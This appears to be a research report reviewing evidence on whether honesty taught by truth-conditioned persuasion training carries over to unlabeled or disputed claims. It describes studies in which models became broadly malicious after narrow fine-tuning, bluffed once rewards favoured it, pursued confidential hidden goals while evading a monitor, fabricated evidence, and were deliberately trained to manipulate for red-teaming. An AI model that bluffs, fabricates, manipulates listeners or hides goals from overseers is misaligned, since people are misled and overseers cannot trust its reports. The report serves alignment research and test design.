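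Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. But Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic, because future models may imitate people much more easily than these students imitated their supervisors. The supervisors were small language models, and the students' earlier training had included an enormous amount of human writing but nothing that taught them to predict small language models.

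Further experiments showed that the student's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of mistakes in its labels. In one, the researchers constructed a supervisor whose answers the student could reproduce exactly. The student learned to do so and ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In another, they flipped correct labels at random to produce the same error rate. The student couldn't predict these errors, so they largely canceled out, and it became substantially more accurate than its labels.

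This supports the earlier point that clerical errors in the labels matter less than shared misconceptions. It also means that trainers can learn little from an error rate alone.

In the most striking experiment, the researchers made the supervisor's verdict trivial to copy by adding it to each question as somebody's opinion and asking what the model thought. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the self-trust method, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although that figure varied a lot between tasks.

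People who ask for advice often reveal what they already think, so conversations contain many sentences like that one. But in this experiment, the stated opinion always matched the training label. In truth-conditioned training, it would match only when the listener and labeler agreed. The danger is therefore greatest on subjects where most listeners and labelers share a mistaken belief.

Another concern is that the models' training text probably contained the answers to many test questions, or close variants of them. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues found some evidence against this concern using image models first trained without labels. A weak supervisor that classified 56.6% of images correctly trained a student to 64.2%, closing about 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the 74.9% ceiling. Recognizing objects in photographs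 is very different from weighing evidence, but the result shows that a student can do better than its supervisor even when its earlier training didn't include the answers.

### Correcting the labels or choosing better labelers

If weak labels are the problem, trainers could ask the strong model to improve them. In "label refinement", the strong model sees a batch of weak labels and writes new ones, which become the training data. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) studied this method mathematically in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, assuming that a model has several ways of responding and that training changes only how often it uses each.

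Under that assumption, refinement works because the strong model infers from the weak labels which way of responding the trainers want. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance to careful explanations and 10% to popular opinions. About one in ten of its new labels will then express a popular opinion, and writing more labels in the same way won't reduce that share. Somerstep and colleagues proved that both refinement and direct training on weak labels leave some error, however much data the trainers collect. They describe a procedure that avoids this error in theory, but say it may not be practical for real tasks.

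The proof doesn't show how large the remaining error would be for a real language model, and their experiment on grade-school math was discouraging. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't learn any mathematical reasoning from weaker models' solutions, and training on refined labels worked less well than training on a capable model's solutions.

Trainers could instead look for better labelers. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the labeler who makes the fewest mistakes can be the wrong choice, because a student inherits only the mistakes it can learn. In one of the paper's examples, the labelers have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest mistakes.

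For a persuasion model, this could mean that a crowd of careless labelers teaches better than a panel of experts from one school of thought, even if the experts are right more often. The model could easily learn the experts' shared mistakes but would have trouble learning the crowd's scattered ones.

Comparing labelers with each other shows only how they differ, not how accurate they are. Suppose one labeler gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.5. They differ by 0.2 whether the best answer is 0.6 and each is slightly off, or the best answer is 0.1 and both are badly wrong. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which all the unlabeled data look identical, but the better supervisor in one is the worse supervisor in the other. Without any correct labels, no method can reliably distinguish the two situations.

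A limited number of correct labels can resolve this, and the number needed depends on how much the unlabeled data leave undecided, not on the size of the student. Trainers can get these labels for forecasts once the outcomes are known, but they may never get them for questions that remain in dispute. The theory covers only students that learn in a linear way, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, so the exact results may not carry over. Shared errors are a problem even without that assumption, because disagreements between labelers can't reveal a mistake they all make.

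### Reward models in unfamiliar domains

Persuasion training needs a scorer for arguments, and one that works on court records may not work on moral dilemmas. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested how well reward models work after such changes. For each of 69 pairs of training and test sets, they trained models to pick which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them on a different kind of instruction.

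Models sometimes generalized surprisingly well from one subject to another. After learning to judge Python programs, a model with 30 billion parameters judged answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Alone, this result might suggest that the model had learned what it means to follow an instruction, whatever the subject.

Tests designed to check for other explanations gave different results. When an instruction forbade something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it, models often preferred the response that disobeyed. They also favored responses that repeated human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues think the models had learned to recognize responses that resemble a certain kind of writer in their training text. On ordinary questions, that kind of writer is helpful and accurate, so preferring such responses looks the same as preferring correct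 ones.

The researchers collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark. Even the best training method scored near or below chance on six of them. They chose these pairs because models did badly on them, so this failure rate is not typical. Larger models did better on tests that only changed the subject matter, but on average they did no better on tests designed to reveal false lessons.

In one of the 15 pairs, the reward model learns to judge math answers and then has to predict which of two comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, received more upvotes. Upvotes record what readers liked rather than what was fair or true, so this is not a direct test of whether a judge trained on checkable claims can evaluate arguments. Upvotes are also hard to predict. A student who checked a sample agreed with the recorded answer only 61% of the time,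 so poor results may be due to the labels as much as to the model.

A persuasion model could learn the same kind of false lesson. It might learn from labeled claims to argue like a confident science writer, because science writers are usually right about chemistry and medicine. It would then argue the same way about the next decade's economy, whether or not it had good reason to believe what it said.

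### Hard claims and unlabeled claims

In all of these studies, the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions and kept them out of training, so the tests used what this report calls held-out claims. Hard questions often lack labels, but some have them, such as a graduate physics problem with a published solution. An easy question can also be unlabeled. The product of 48,317 and 2,906 is probably in nobody's training set, though a calculator could compute it in a moment. For persuasion, the important distinction is whether anyone could produce a reliable label if they tried.

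Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come closest to treating missing labels as a separate problem. They distinguish a student's ability to correct its supervisor's wrong labels from its ability to do well on examples the supervisor left unlabeled. In their example, the supervisor labels reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible", and skips the rest. A student that only counts words might learn those two words and be useless on every other review, but a student that is already good at recognizing texts with similar meanings can extend the labels to reviews that contain neither word.

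Their explanation is that similar examples constrain each other. If an unlabeled example has many correctly labeled neighbors, and the student tends to treat neighbors alike, the student can't get that example wrong without also getting many of the labeled ones wrong, which training discourages. A student can correct a wrong label surrounded by right ones for the same reason.

This suggests that unlabeled claims should be safest when they have many labeled neighbors. A claim about whether a particular drug interacts with grapefruit juice has many, because researchers have tested so many similar drugs. A claim about whether a four-day week would raise one company's output has fewer. The nearest neighbors of a moral dilemma are mostly other moral dilemmas, which have no labels either. Lang and colleagues also assume that every example, labeled or not, has a true answer, so their guarantees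 can't apply to questions that don't have one.

The evidence bears most directly on claims that only experts can check, such as whether a proof is valid, because these are hard in the same way as the test questions. Forecasts, by contrast, are hard because some of the relevant information doesn't exist yet. The best available answer is a probability, and tests that mark each answer right or wrong don't measure whether a model gives good probabilities.

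The evidence is weaker still for disputed questions. Hase and colleagues say that disagreement among equally qualified people can make a question hard, provided they agree that an objective answer exists. But the study tested only questions with reliable labels, and Hase and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to questions that people could hardly label reliably even with great effort, such as unsolved scientific ones.

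### Right answers and fair arguments

A model that chooses which side to argue earns more reward the more often it picks the correct one. So if a weakly supervised student's accuracy carried over to choosing sides, listeners would end up with more accurate beliefs.

Success in a weak-to-strong experiment would not show how the model argues, because the student only outputs a yes, a no or a chess move and never has to convince anyone. A model could recover the whole performance gap and still support its correct conclusions with invented studies. Testing whether honesty spreads from one kind of claim to another would require experiments that train and measure honesty.

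The step-by-step evaluator built by Sun and colleagues comes closest to grading the argument. It scored each line of a solution, so it could reject a correct answer with a faulty derivation, and after training on easy problems it remained useful on hard ones. A similar evaluator for persuasion could learn from labeled claims to spot a conclusion that doesn't follow or a statistic that doesn't match its source. Those faults look much the same whether or not anyone knows the right conclusion, so this is one of the more promising ways to extend supervision to unlabeled claims.

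But an evaluator that checks steps one at a time wouldn't catch an argument that misleads with true statements, because it wouldn't detect an omitted study. It would need a standard for selecting evidence fairly, and informed people disagree about that standard on the questions that lack labels.

### Grading without an answer key

To calculate a performance gap, researchers need correct answers to score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. They don't have correct answers for disputed claims, so they can't calculate the gap. They could still train a model on people's labels for those claims, but they wouldn't know whether it had become more accurate than the labels or memorized the labelers' opinions.

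The experiments show how agreement with supervisors' labels could mislead trainers who lack the correct answers. On language tasks, stopping training when the students' true accuracy peaked recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when their agreement with the labels peaked. Trainers needed the correct answers to find the better stopping point. Without them, they would have seen the students agree more and more with their supervisors, and might reasonably have taken that for progress.

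Burns and colleagues suggest signs of good generalization that don't require an answer key. For example, a student model should be willing to disagree with its supervisor, and its answers should be consistent with each other. Trainers could check for both on disputed claims. But a model that has absorbed one school of thought can be perfectly consistent, and when it disagrees with its labelers, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is right.

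## Does honesty learned on some claims show up on others?

A model that picks the right side of an unlabeled claim still has to argue for it fairly. Truth-conditioned training is more likely to teach this if honesty is one trait in a model, which training on some claims would strengthen everywhere, than if it is many separate habits.

There is decent evidence both that honesty learned on some claims carries over to others and that it doesn't. Bad behavior learned from narrow training can spread surprisingly far, and models that learn to admit factual mistakes can start confessing to other things. But models learn to bluff on tasks where bluffing is rewarded, even while their internal activity distinguishes true from false. Apart from the prosecutor models of Wei and colleagues, almost none of this evidence involves persuasion.

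### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called "emergent misalignment". Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and found that training on wrong advice in any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, had the same effect. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice in the same subjects showed no such change.

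Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which is closer to persuasion training. When they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers in one subject, it became misaligned more broadly. A reward is a number, so it gives the model much less information than thousands of written examples. The researchers take the model's broad misalignment after such limited feedback as a sign that this behavior is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

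The effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75%. The 3% of wrong labels in the earlier example is far below either figure, although the researchers warn that smaller shares than theirs might also cause misalignment. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly malicious, but did become more deceptive. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. So even a change that spreads widely may affect only some unlabeled claims.

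Most of these experiments used training data about a single thing. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuning can shift a model's ideology, cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that such narrow data is a poor stand-in for a full training run, where a model also sees many other examples. Persuasion training on a varied set of claims might therefore have weaker side effects, good or bad.

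### Choosing among familiar characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer one explanation for why fine-tuning a model on insecure code would lead it to give advice about robbing banks. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model act more like the sort of character who would write it, including that character's other bad habits. In the full post, they call this a useful mental model but say they are unsure how completely it explains the behavior of AI assistants.

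Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They checked which features became more active after training on bad advice. One of the strongest responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning this "toxic persona" feature up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the misaligned reasoning models also described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

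Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the structure exists before the bad training. Removing a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned responses from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size changed nothing. Adding those directions to a model that had never had the bad training made up to 45.4% of its responses misaligned. Removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, which suggests that the narrow and broad changes depended on the same directions. These results come from one 14-billion-parameter model.

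If training selects characters, the effect of a truth-conditioned reward depends on which character best fits the arguments it rewards. A careful scientist would argue for the labeled side of most claims, but so would an exam candidate who knows what the examiners want, or a lawyer who only takes cases she can win. All three would say similar things about boiling points, but the exam candidate has no reason to be candid about a question that will never be on an exam. The model would bring the whole character it learned to unlabeled claims, and that character might not be the scientist's.

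Simplicity probably helps explain why the change is broad. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a broad change of character is an easier solution for the model than a narrow one. This agrees with the earlier argument that selective honesty is harder to learn than general honesty, but the finding doesn't show which broad character the model would adopt.

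*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds a second explanation, based on experiments with four families of models. Fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, as well as shift it toward a worse character. If training only selects characters, good training should be able to select a good one. But damage can only explain how bad behavior spreads, since losing the ability to keep characters distinct wouldn't make a model more honest.

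### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) is the most direct test of whether honesty spreads. It trained GPT-4.1 on very simple confessions, using 385 factual questions that the researchers wrote at about high-school level. The model answers correctly in half of the 770 training conversations and falsely in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model always answers honestly.

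They then gave the model much longer tasks with a secret goal. In one, it had to book conference travel using only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. In another, it tutored a user while trying to get their email address. Its instructions told it to keep the goal strictly confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a hidden goal. The retrained model nearly always did, and it almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. Over several questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

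Going from admitting a wrong answer about biology to exposing a secret goal is a big jump. The model becoming less obedient may explain part of this, because its instructions said to keep the goal secret. When the researchers gave it system instructions that conflicted with a user's, it followed the system instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. They doubt that reduced obedience was the main cause.

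The confessions also didn't change the model's conduct. The training made it honest about what it had been told to do, but it still carried out its hidden goals about as often as before and evaded an automated monitor just as well. A persuasion model that behaved the same way would give the manager a lopsided case for the four-day week, then admit that it was lopsided if she asked.

### Labels and beliefs

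In another experiment directly relevant to the reward for truth-conditioned training, Li and colleagues collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. On these questions, the recorded answer conflicts with what the model appears to believe, so the researchers could train confessions to follow either one.

Suppose the model firmly believes the answer is Paris, but the answer key says Lyon. In the version that followed the key, the model learned to call "Paris" false and "Lyon" true, and its honesty about hidden goals mostly disappeared. In the version that followed the model's belief, it learned the reverse, and much, but not all, of that honesty returned, even though every confession was factually wrong.

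So the habit that spread seems to have been reporting what the model believed. Truth-conditioned training, like the first version, rewards the model according to the label. If the result carries over, including too many claims where the model disagrees with the label could weaken the generalization that trainers want.

One remedy would be to ask the model plainly about each claim before training and drop the claims on which it disagrees with the label. This would also remove mislabeled claims where the model's answer is correct, which are the ones that reward predicting the label. But training would then no longer correct the model's mistakes, so its beliefs on unlabeled claims might be less accurate even if it reported them more faithfully. Trainers could correct its factual knowledge separately, before persuasion training starts.

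I think this is a promising idea that still needs testing, because the experiment fine-tuned one model on written answers and didn't use a reward.

### Restoring what a model already knows

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test, using models that their Chinese developers had trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. The models often gave false answers about these topics but occasionally gave correct ones, so they must have known some of the facts.

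The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models on general examples of honesty that did not involve the censored topics. In one of the two main formats, the instructions encouraged the model to deceive, but it answered honestly. In the other, the model confessed after deceiving the user. The researchers then tested the models on 90 questions about censored topics, with more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include.

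The smaller model improved most. Across ten answers to each question, it revealed 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% after. The training examples didn't contain these facts, so the model must have known them already. This is good evidence that honesty can spread to subjects outside the training set, although no method the researchers tried got rid of all false answers.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and replies not designed to teach honesty, also made the models more truthful. The honesty examples worked better, but some of their benefit may have come from disrupting the censorship rather than from teaching honesty. Fine-tuning on the same chat questions with replies written by DeepSeek made the models less honest, so not all fine-tuning has this effect.

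Truth-conditioned training could produce the same confusion. If a model had learned to flatter its users and persuasion training happened to disrupt that habit, the model would become more candid with the manager about her four-day week even if the truth condition had no effect.

### When bluffing pays

*Honesty Is a Race* suggests that honesty can depend on the rewards in a particular task. In one of its experiments, a model has to say whether a short computer program is correct. If it says the program is buggy, it has to give an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can confirm. If it says the program is correct, it gets the reward without any check, even when the program is buggy.

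Let b be the reward for "correct", r the reward for a confirmed bug, and p the chance that the model's attempt to demonstrate a bug succeeds. An honest attempt on a buggy program earns pr on average, and a bluff earns b. Honesty should survive when

pr / b > 1.

One of the models had a success rate of 0.735 before this training. With r = 1, an honest attempt earns 0.735 on average, so a reward of 0.9 for "correct" favors bluffing and a reward of 0.5 favors honesty.

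The paper tests this rule in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, programs and grade-school math. No run above the threshold ended with honesty collapsing. Most runs well below it collapsed, but some just below it recovered, because the models got better at honest attempts while they were still making them. At a ratio of 0.95 on one set of logic puzzles, all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honest verdicts. When honest attempts were instead rewarded at random, with the same average reward at the start, every run below the threshold collapsed.

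These were small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The results show that honesty can disappear from a task when the reward there favors bluffing, whatever general honesty the model began with. This adds to the earlier worry about also training a model on users' ratings of open questions. The results don't show that honesty stays confined to the task where it was learned, because no experiment checked whether bluffing on one task led to dishonesty on another.

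Training on some items did affect a model's answers on others within the same task, but it spread a bias toward one verdict rather than honesty. When the researchers trained a model on buggy programs alone, it learned to call everything buggy. After 30 steps, it called none of the correct programs correct, compared with 80% before training. Rewarding confirmed bugs too heavily had a similar effect, and two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A persuasion model trained mostly on claims labeled "false" might likewise learn to argue against claims by default, which could easily be mistaken for honest skepticism on an unlabeled claim.

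### Paying for "I don't know"

A reward can also preserve honesty about uncertainty or remove it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards for answering factual questions. One paid +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other paid +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the average results for a model with 7 billion parameters, answering from memory on four sets of questions:

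| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| "I don't know" pays the same as a wrong answer | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| "I don't know" pays more than a wrong answer | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The signed belief shift resembles the better of these rewards, and the softer variant without a penalty has the same flaw as the other. But all four question sets have recorded answers, so the results don't show whether a model would also hold back on a question nobody can settle.

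### What probes can show

Researchers can also look for a shared signal of honesty inside a model. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights chosen to score one group of examples high and another low. If the same weights also separate the two groups on a different subject, the subjects may share a signal.

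Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two copies of each of five small models, one on correct answers to questions about common misconceptions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then trained a probe on activations from these questions to identify which copy had produced them. The probe was also nearly perfect on school and college subjects for four of the models. For the smallest model, it ranked a pair of examples correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

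This result may reflect one general signal of dishonesty or, more simply, the probe may have partly detected which copy of the model it was given. Any fine-tuning leaves a recognizable mark on a model's activations, and that mark would still be there when the subject changed. Zolfaghari trained two more copies on data that didn't differ in honesty, and a probe could tell those apart almost perfectly too. The two signals barely overlapped, which counts against the simpler explanation, but the check had limited power because most of the probes were already close to perfect.

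The signal also depended on how the questions were worded, which a general signal of dishonesty should hardly do. When Zolfaghari paraphrased the misconception questions, the probe's accuracy at ranking pairs fell to between 52% and 59%. An attempt to change the models' honesty by adding the signal to their activations was inconclusive, partly because it often turned their answers into repetitive nonsense.

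Casademunt and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing different copies by training their probe on one model at a time. They used pairs of identical statements, one preceded by an instruction to give accurate information and the other by an instruction to give false information. The probe then detected many false answers about censored topics, which were not in its training data. This is better evidence that different subjects share a signal.

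But a model could use the same internal truth signal for every claim and still answer honestly only where honesty is rewarded. The censored models carried this signal while giving false answers. The bluffing models in *Honesty Is a Race* are an even clearer case. A probe fitted before training could still rank the two kinds of logic puzzle correctly at least 92% of the time after the models' honesty had collapsed, so they still represented the difference that they had stopped reporting.

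### Do good habits spread as easily as bad ones?

Wang and colleagues found that the benefits of good training can spread quickly beyond the topic trained on in at least one situation. They took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, only 0.5% of its responses were still misaligned. However, it remained more likely to write insecure code than a model they had retrained on secure code.

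This was a return to a character that developers had already trained extensively, which is probably easier than making an honest model more honest. A helpful assistant is unlikely to give bad advice, so learning to do so requires a large change, but it has little to learn from good advice that it would have given anyway.

Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that confession training worked well when the model also learned to produce the false answers it then admitted to. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model only learned to admit false answers that the researchers had placed in the conversation. One explanation they offer is that learning to give false answers made the model less reliable at admitting them, so the confession training had more to correct.

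Truth-conditioned training has an advantage here because the model learns from its own arguments. If the model initially oversells false claims, the penalty will have many arguments to correct. If it already argues honestly about labeled claims, training may hardly change it, and any dishonesty on unlabeled claims could remain. Trainers might gain more from labeled claims on which the model currently tends to mislead than from a larger set on which it is already honest.

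### Answering and persuading

No published study seems to have compared how honesty learned by answering questions generalizes with how honesty learned by persuading people does. There is reason to expect a difference. A model can admit in one word that an answer was false, and it only has to consult what it believes. An argument involves many choices about which evidence to include and how strongly to put it, and a model can get each one slightly wrong without stating anything it disbelieves.

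The persuader's reward also depends on how its listener reacts, whereas the correct response in the confession experiments didn't depend on anyone's reaction. The persuader gets more reward the further it shifts the listener's view, so even on labeled claims the training pushes it to be effective as well as truthful. If training selects characters, this favors one who cares about winning. The spread of fabrication among the prosecutor models suggests that such a character can appear well outside the courtroom, though the truth condition might select a better one.

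The work on censored models suggests a way to reward honesty without labels. Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models spotted falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. The researchers suggest that good lie detectors could one day replace recorded answers in honesty training. For persuasion, trainers could ask a separate copy of the model whether it believes each statement in an argument, and penalize the persuader when the copy doesn't. This would work on claims nobody can label, but it would catch only falsehoods the model can recognize. Paltering would still pass, because it misleads with true statements.

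## How could held-out claims test whether honest arguing generalizes?

Researchers could train a model on labeled claims from some topics, then see how it argues about other topics whose answers they know but kept out of training. The methods already exist, though nobody seems to have combined them into this test. The design below takes three of its main ideas from published proposals. The rest, including the numbers in the worked examples, is this report's own unless a source is named.

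If the model argued honestly on unfamiliar topics and with unfamiliar listeners, while experts checked its arguments for omissions, most explanations that involve dishonesty would become implausible. The remaining doubt would be whether it also argues honestly about claims that nobody can score.

### Three published proposals

The closest template comes from research on how people could supervise models that know more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops Ajeya Cotra's idea of "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who come in only at the end to score the result and catch mistakes.

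In a demonstration by Bowman and colleagues, two groups of five people each answered 100 difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. One group had specialist exam questions, and the other had five minutes per question to work with a story of about 5,000 words. Participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Bowman and colleagues scored the answers with existing answer keys instead of experts, which they describe as a relaxation of the original idea. Replacing experts this way would be a greater loss in a test of persuasion, because scoring against an answer key wouldn't reveal that a speaker had left out a study.

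In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests using forecasts about the next 1 to 12 months as a "lab" for forecasts more than a year ahead. The outcomes of the shorter forecasts are soon known, so researchers can find out which arguments and which ways of working with an AI lead people to accurate predictions. People could then apply those lessons to the longer forecasts. Finnveden wants people to be able to understand the lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, so that the lessons generalize sensibly.

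His lab would also include a red team that tries to make the AI as subtly misleading as possible. If people who took its advice made terrible forecasts without noticing anything wrong, he would assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about long-range forecasts too.

Davidson (2023), in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, proposes studying manipulation in order to detect it:

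1. Train a persuader to convince people of both true and false statements whose answers the researchers know, using manipulation if that works.
2. Have a second AI identify the techniques it used, in terms that people can check.
3. Train more limited AIs to recognize those techniques in other arguments.

These detectors wouldn't need the right answer, so researchers could also use them on unlabeled claims. But in a comment under the post, Wei Dai asked whether this would work in philosophy, where we have no list of statements we are sure of and no clear idea of what counts as manipulation. He added that some deceptive tactics could be specific to philosophy, so training on other topics wouldn't reveal them. Finnveden replied that learning what works where feedback exists, then applying it elsewhere, was one of the few plausible ways to do better than having AIs imitate our own reasoning.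 Truth-conditioned training also relies on what is learned with feedback carrying over to claims without it.

### Which claims to withhold

Researchers should withhold whole topics from training, such as everything about drugs or everything about labor economics. Withholding a random tenth of the labeled claims would be the simplest design, but it would test very little. If the training set contains 40 claims about how drugs interact with grapefruit juice, a model can handle the forty-first by treating it like the other 40.

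Researchers still need new claims on the familiar topics for comparison, because testing the model on its training claims would not separate what it learned about arguing from what it memorized.

The claims should vary in difficulty as well as topic. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which studies how to get truthful answers from models that sometimes give false ones, calls the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". It leaves out the middle half, which keeps the two groups clearly apart. A persuasion experiment could train a model on the easy quarter of the familiar topics and include the hard quarter of the withheld topics in the test.

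Some of the withheld claims should be forecasts that resolve after training ends, so their answers can't be in the model's training text or labels. Finnveden suggests having AI systems write forecasting questions and later look up the outcomes, which could supply thousands of claims cheaply.

For forecasts, researchers should measure how much the listener's squared error falls, because the signed belief shift rewards overselling.

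### Claims that only look checkable

To detect selective honesty, researchers have to vary a claim's appearance separately from whether anyone has the answer:

| | Looks checkable | Looks like a matter of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has the answer | Acetone boils at a lower temperature than water | A four-day week would raise output at a firm that has secretly tried it |
| Nobody has the answer | A certain Bronze Age town had more than 3,000 inhabitants at its peak | A grown child should move home to care for a sick parent |

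The top right cell is the most useful because the firm's private results give researchers an answer to score against, but nothing about the claim suggests that an answer exists. In the bottom row, researchers can score only how the model argues, not its conclusion.

Comparing the two cells in the top row isn't quite fair, because there is more public evidence about acetone than about the firm. A better comparison uses one claim with two introductions. The model might see "Output per worker rose during the firm's four-day-week trial" as a database entry, or after a remark that people disagree about it. The listener sees the same neutral wording in both cases. If the model argues less honestly after the second introduction, the difference must come from how the claim was presented to the model.

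A model's answers can also mislead researchers by tracking something other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting accurate answers from models on subjects without reliable labels. In one test, which asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. In another, the methods had to pick the correct one of two math solutions. Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

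Held-out claims could easily have the same kind of flaw. If most of the true claims happen to favor one political side, a model that always argues for that side will look honest. Researchers should choose the claims so that true and false ones are equally likely to favor each side, to agree with what the listener already believes, and to affirm something rather than deny it.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political value statements, which have no correct answer. A good method would have been confident about the math and noncommittal about the values, but every method they tested was about equally confident about both. They note that some methods could tell the two kinds apart just because they looked so different. In a persuasion test, the claims without answers should therefore resemble the claims with answers as closely as possible.

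### Choosing sides and meeting new listeners

For each claim, researchers would start three separate conversations. In the first, they would ask the model plainly whether the claim is true. In the second, they would let it pick a side and persuade a listener. In the third, they would assign it a side, which would be the true one half the time.

Comparing the first two shows whether the model argues for what it says it believes. Researchers should also ask the plain question of the model from before training, because persuasion training can change the answers, as it did for the prosecutor models trained by Wei and colleagues. A match between the trained model's argument and its answer is much less reassuring if training changed that answer from right to wrong.

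Assigning sides shows what the model does under instructions and lets researchers calculate the persuasion asymmetry. Researchers should record refusals and concessions as results rather than discard those conversations, because a model that concedes whenever its assigned side is false is behaving honestly.

Researchers should also test the persuader on people and on several new listener models, some knowledgeable and some not. It may have learned to be candid only with listeners that react like the one it trained with. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* trained a persuader against one listener model and found that it was also more persuasive with two others from different developers, so persuasive skill can carry over to new listeners. That doesn't show that honesty does.

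The debate study by Carro and colleagues offers a good way to choose participants. The researchers asked people about their beliefs beforehand and arranged for about half to start out right and half wrong. With this split, a test can count how many people a speaker corrects and how many it misleads, instead of averaging the two together.

### Grading what the model leaves out

Fact-checking arguments on a large scale is feasible. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that 19 language models made while discussing political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*). But a speaker can mislead people using only accurate claims, so experts also need to grade omissions and misleading framing.

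To make this less subjective, experts could list the facts a fair argument about each claim should mention, before reading any model's argument. Then, without knowing which model wrote each argument, they would check which of those facts it included. They would also judge what a reader who knew nothing else would conclude from it, and whether the evidence supports that conclusion. Experts' time is expensive, so they might grade a few hundred arguments per model, compare an AI grader's grades with their own, and leave the rest to the AI grader.

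Finnveden also suggests testing whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after discussing related questions with an AI. If they get worse, the AI may be misleading them. Suppose a model persuades a manager that a four-day week won't raise output. Researchers could ask her what share of published trials found that output fell. If her answer is further from the truth than before the conversation, the model probably gave her a one-sided view of the evidence, even if its conclusion was right.

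Carro and colleagues tried something similar. They had people read a debate, then asked some of them about a related subtopic that the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They present this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the change was far from statistically significant. A test that depends on such questions would need many more participants.

### Comparison models

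A good score on held-out claims means little unless it is compared with other models' scores. One of these models would be the untrained model. The others would start from the same weights as the model being tested and train on the same claims for the same number of steps.

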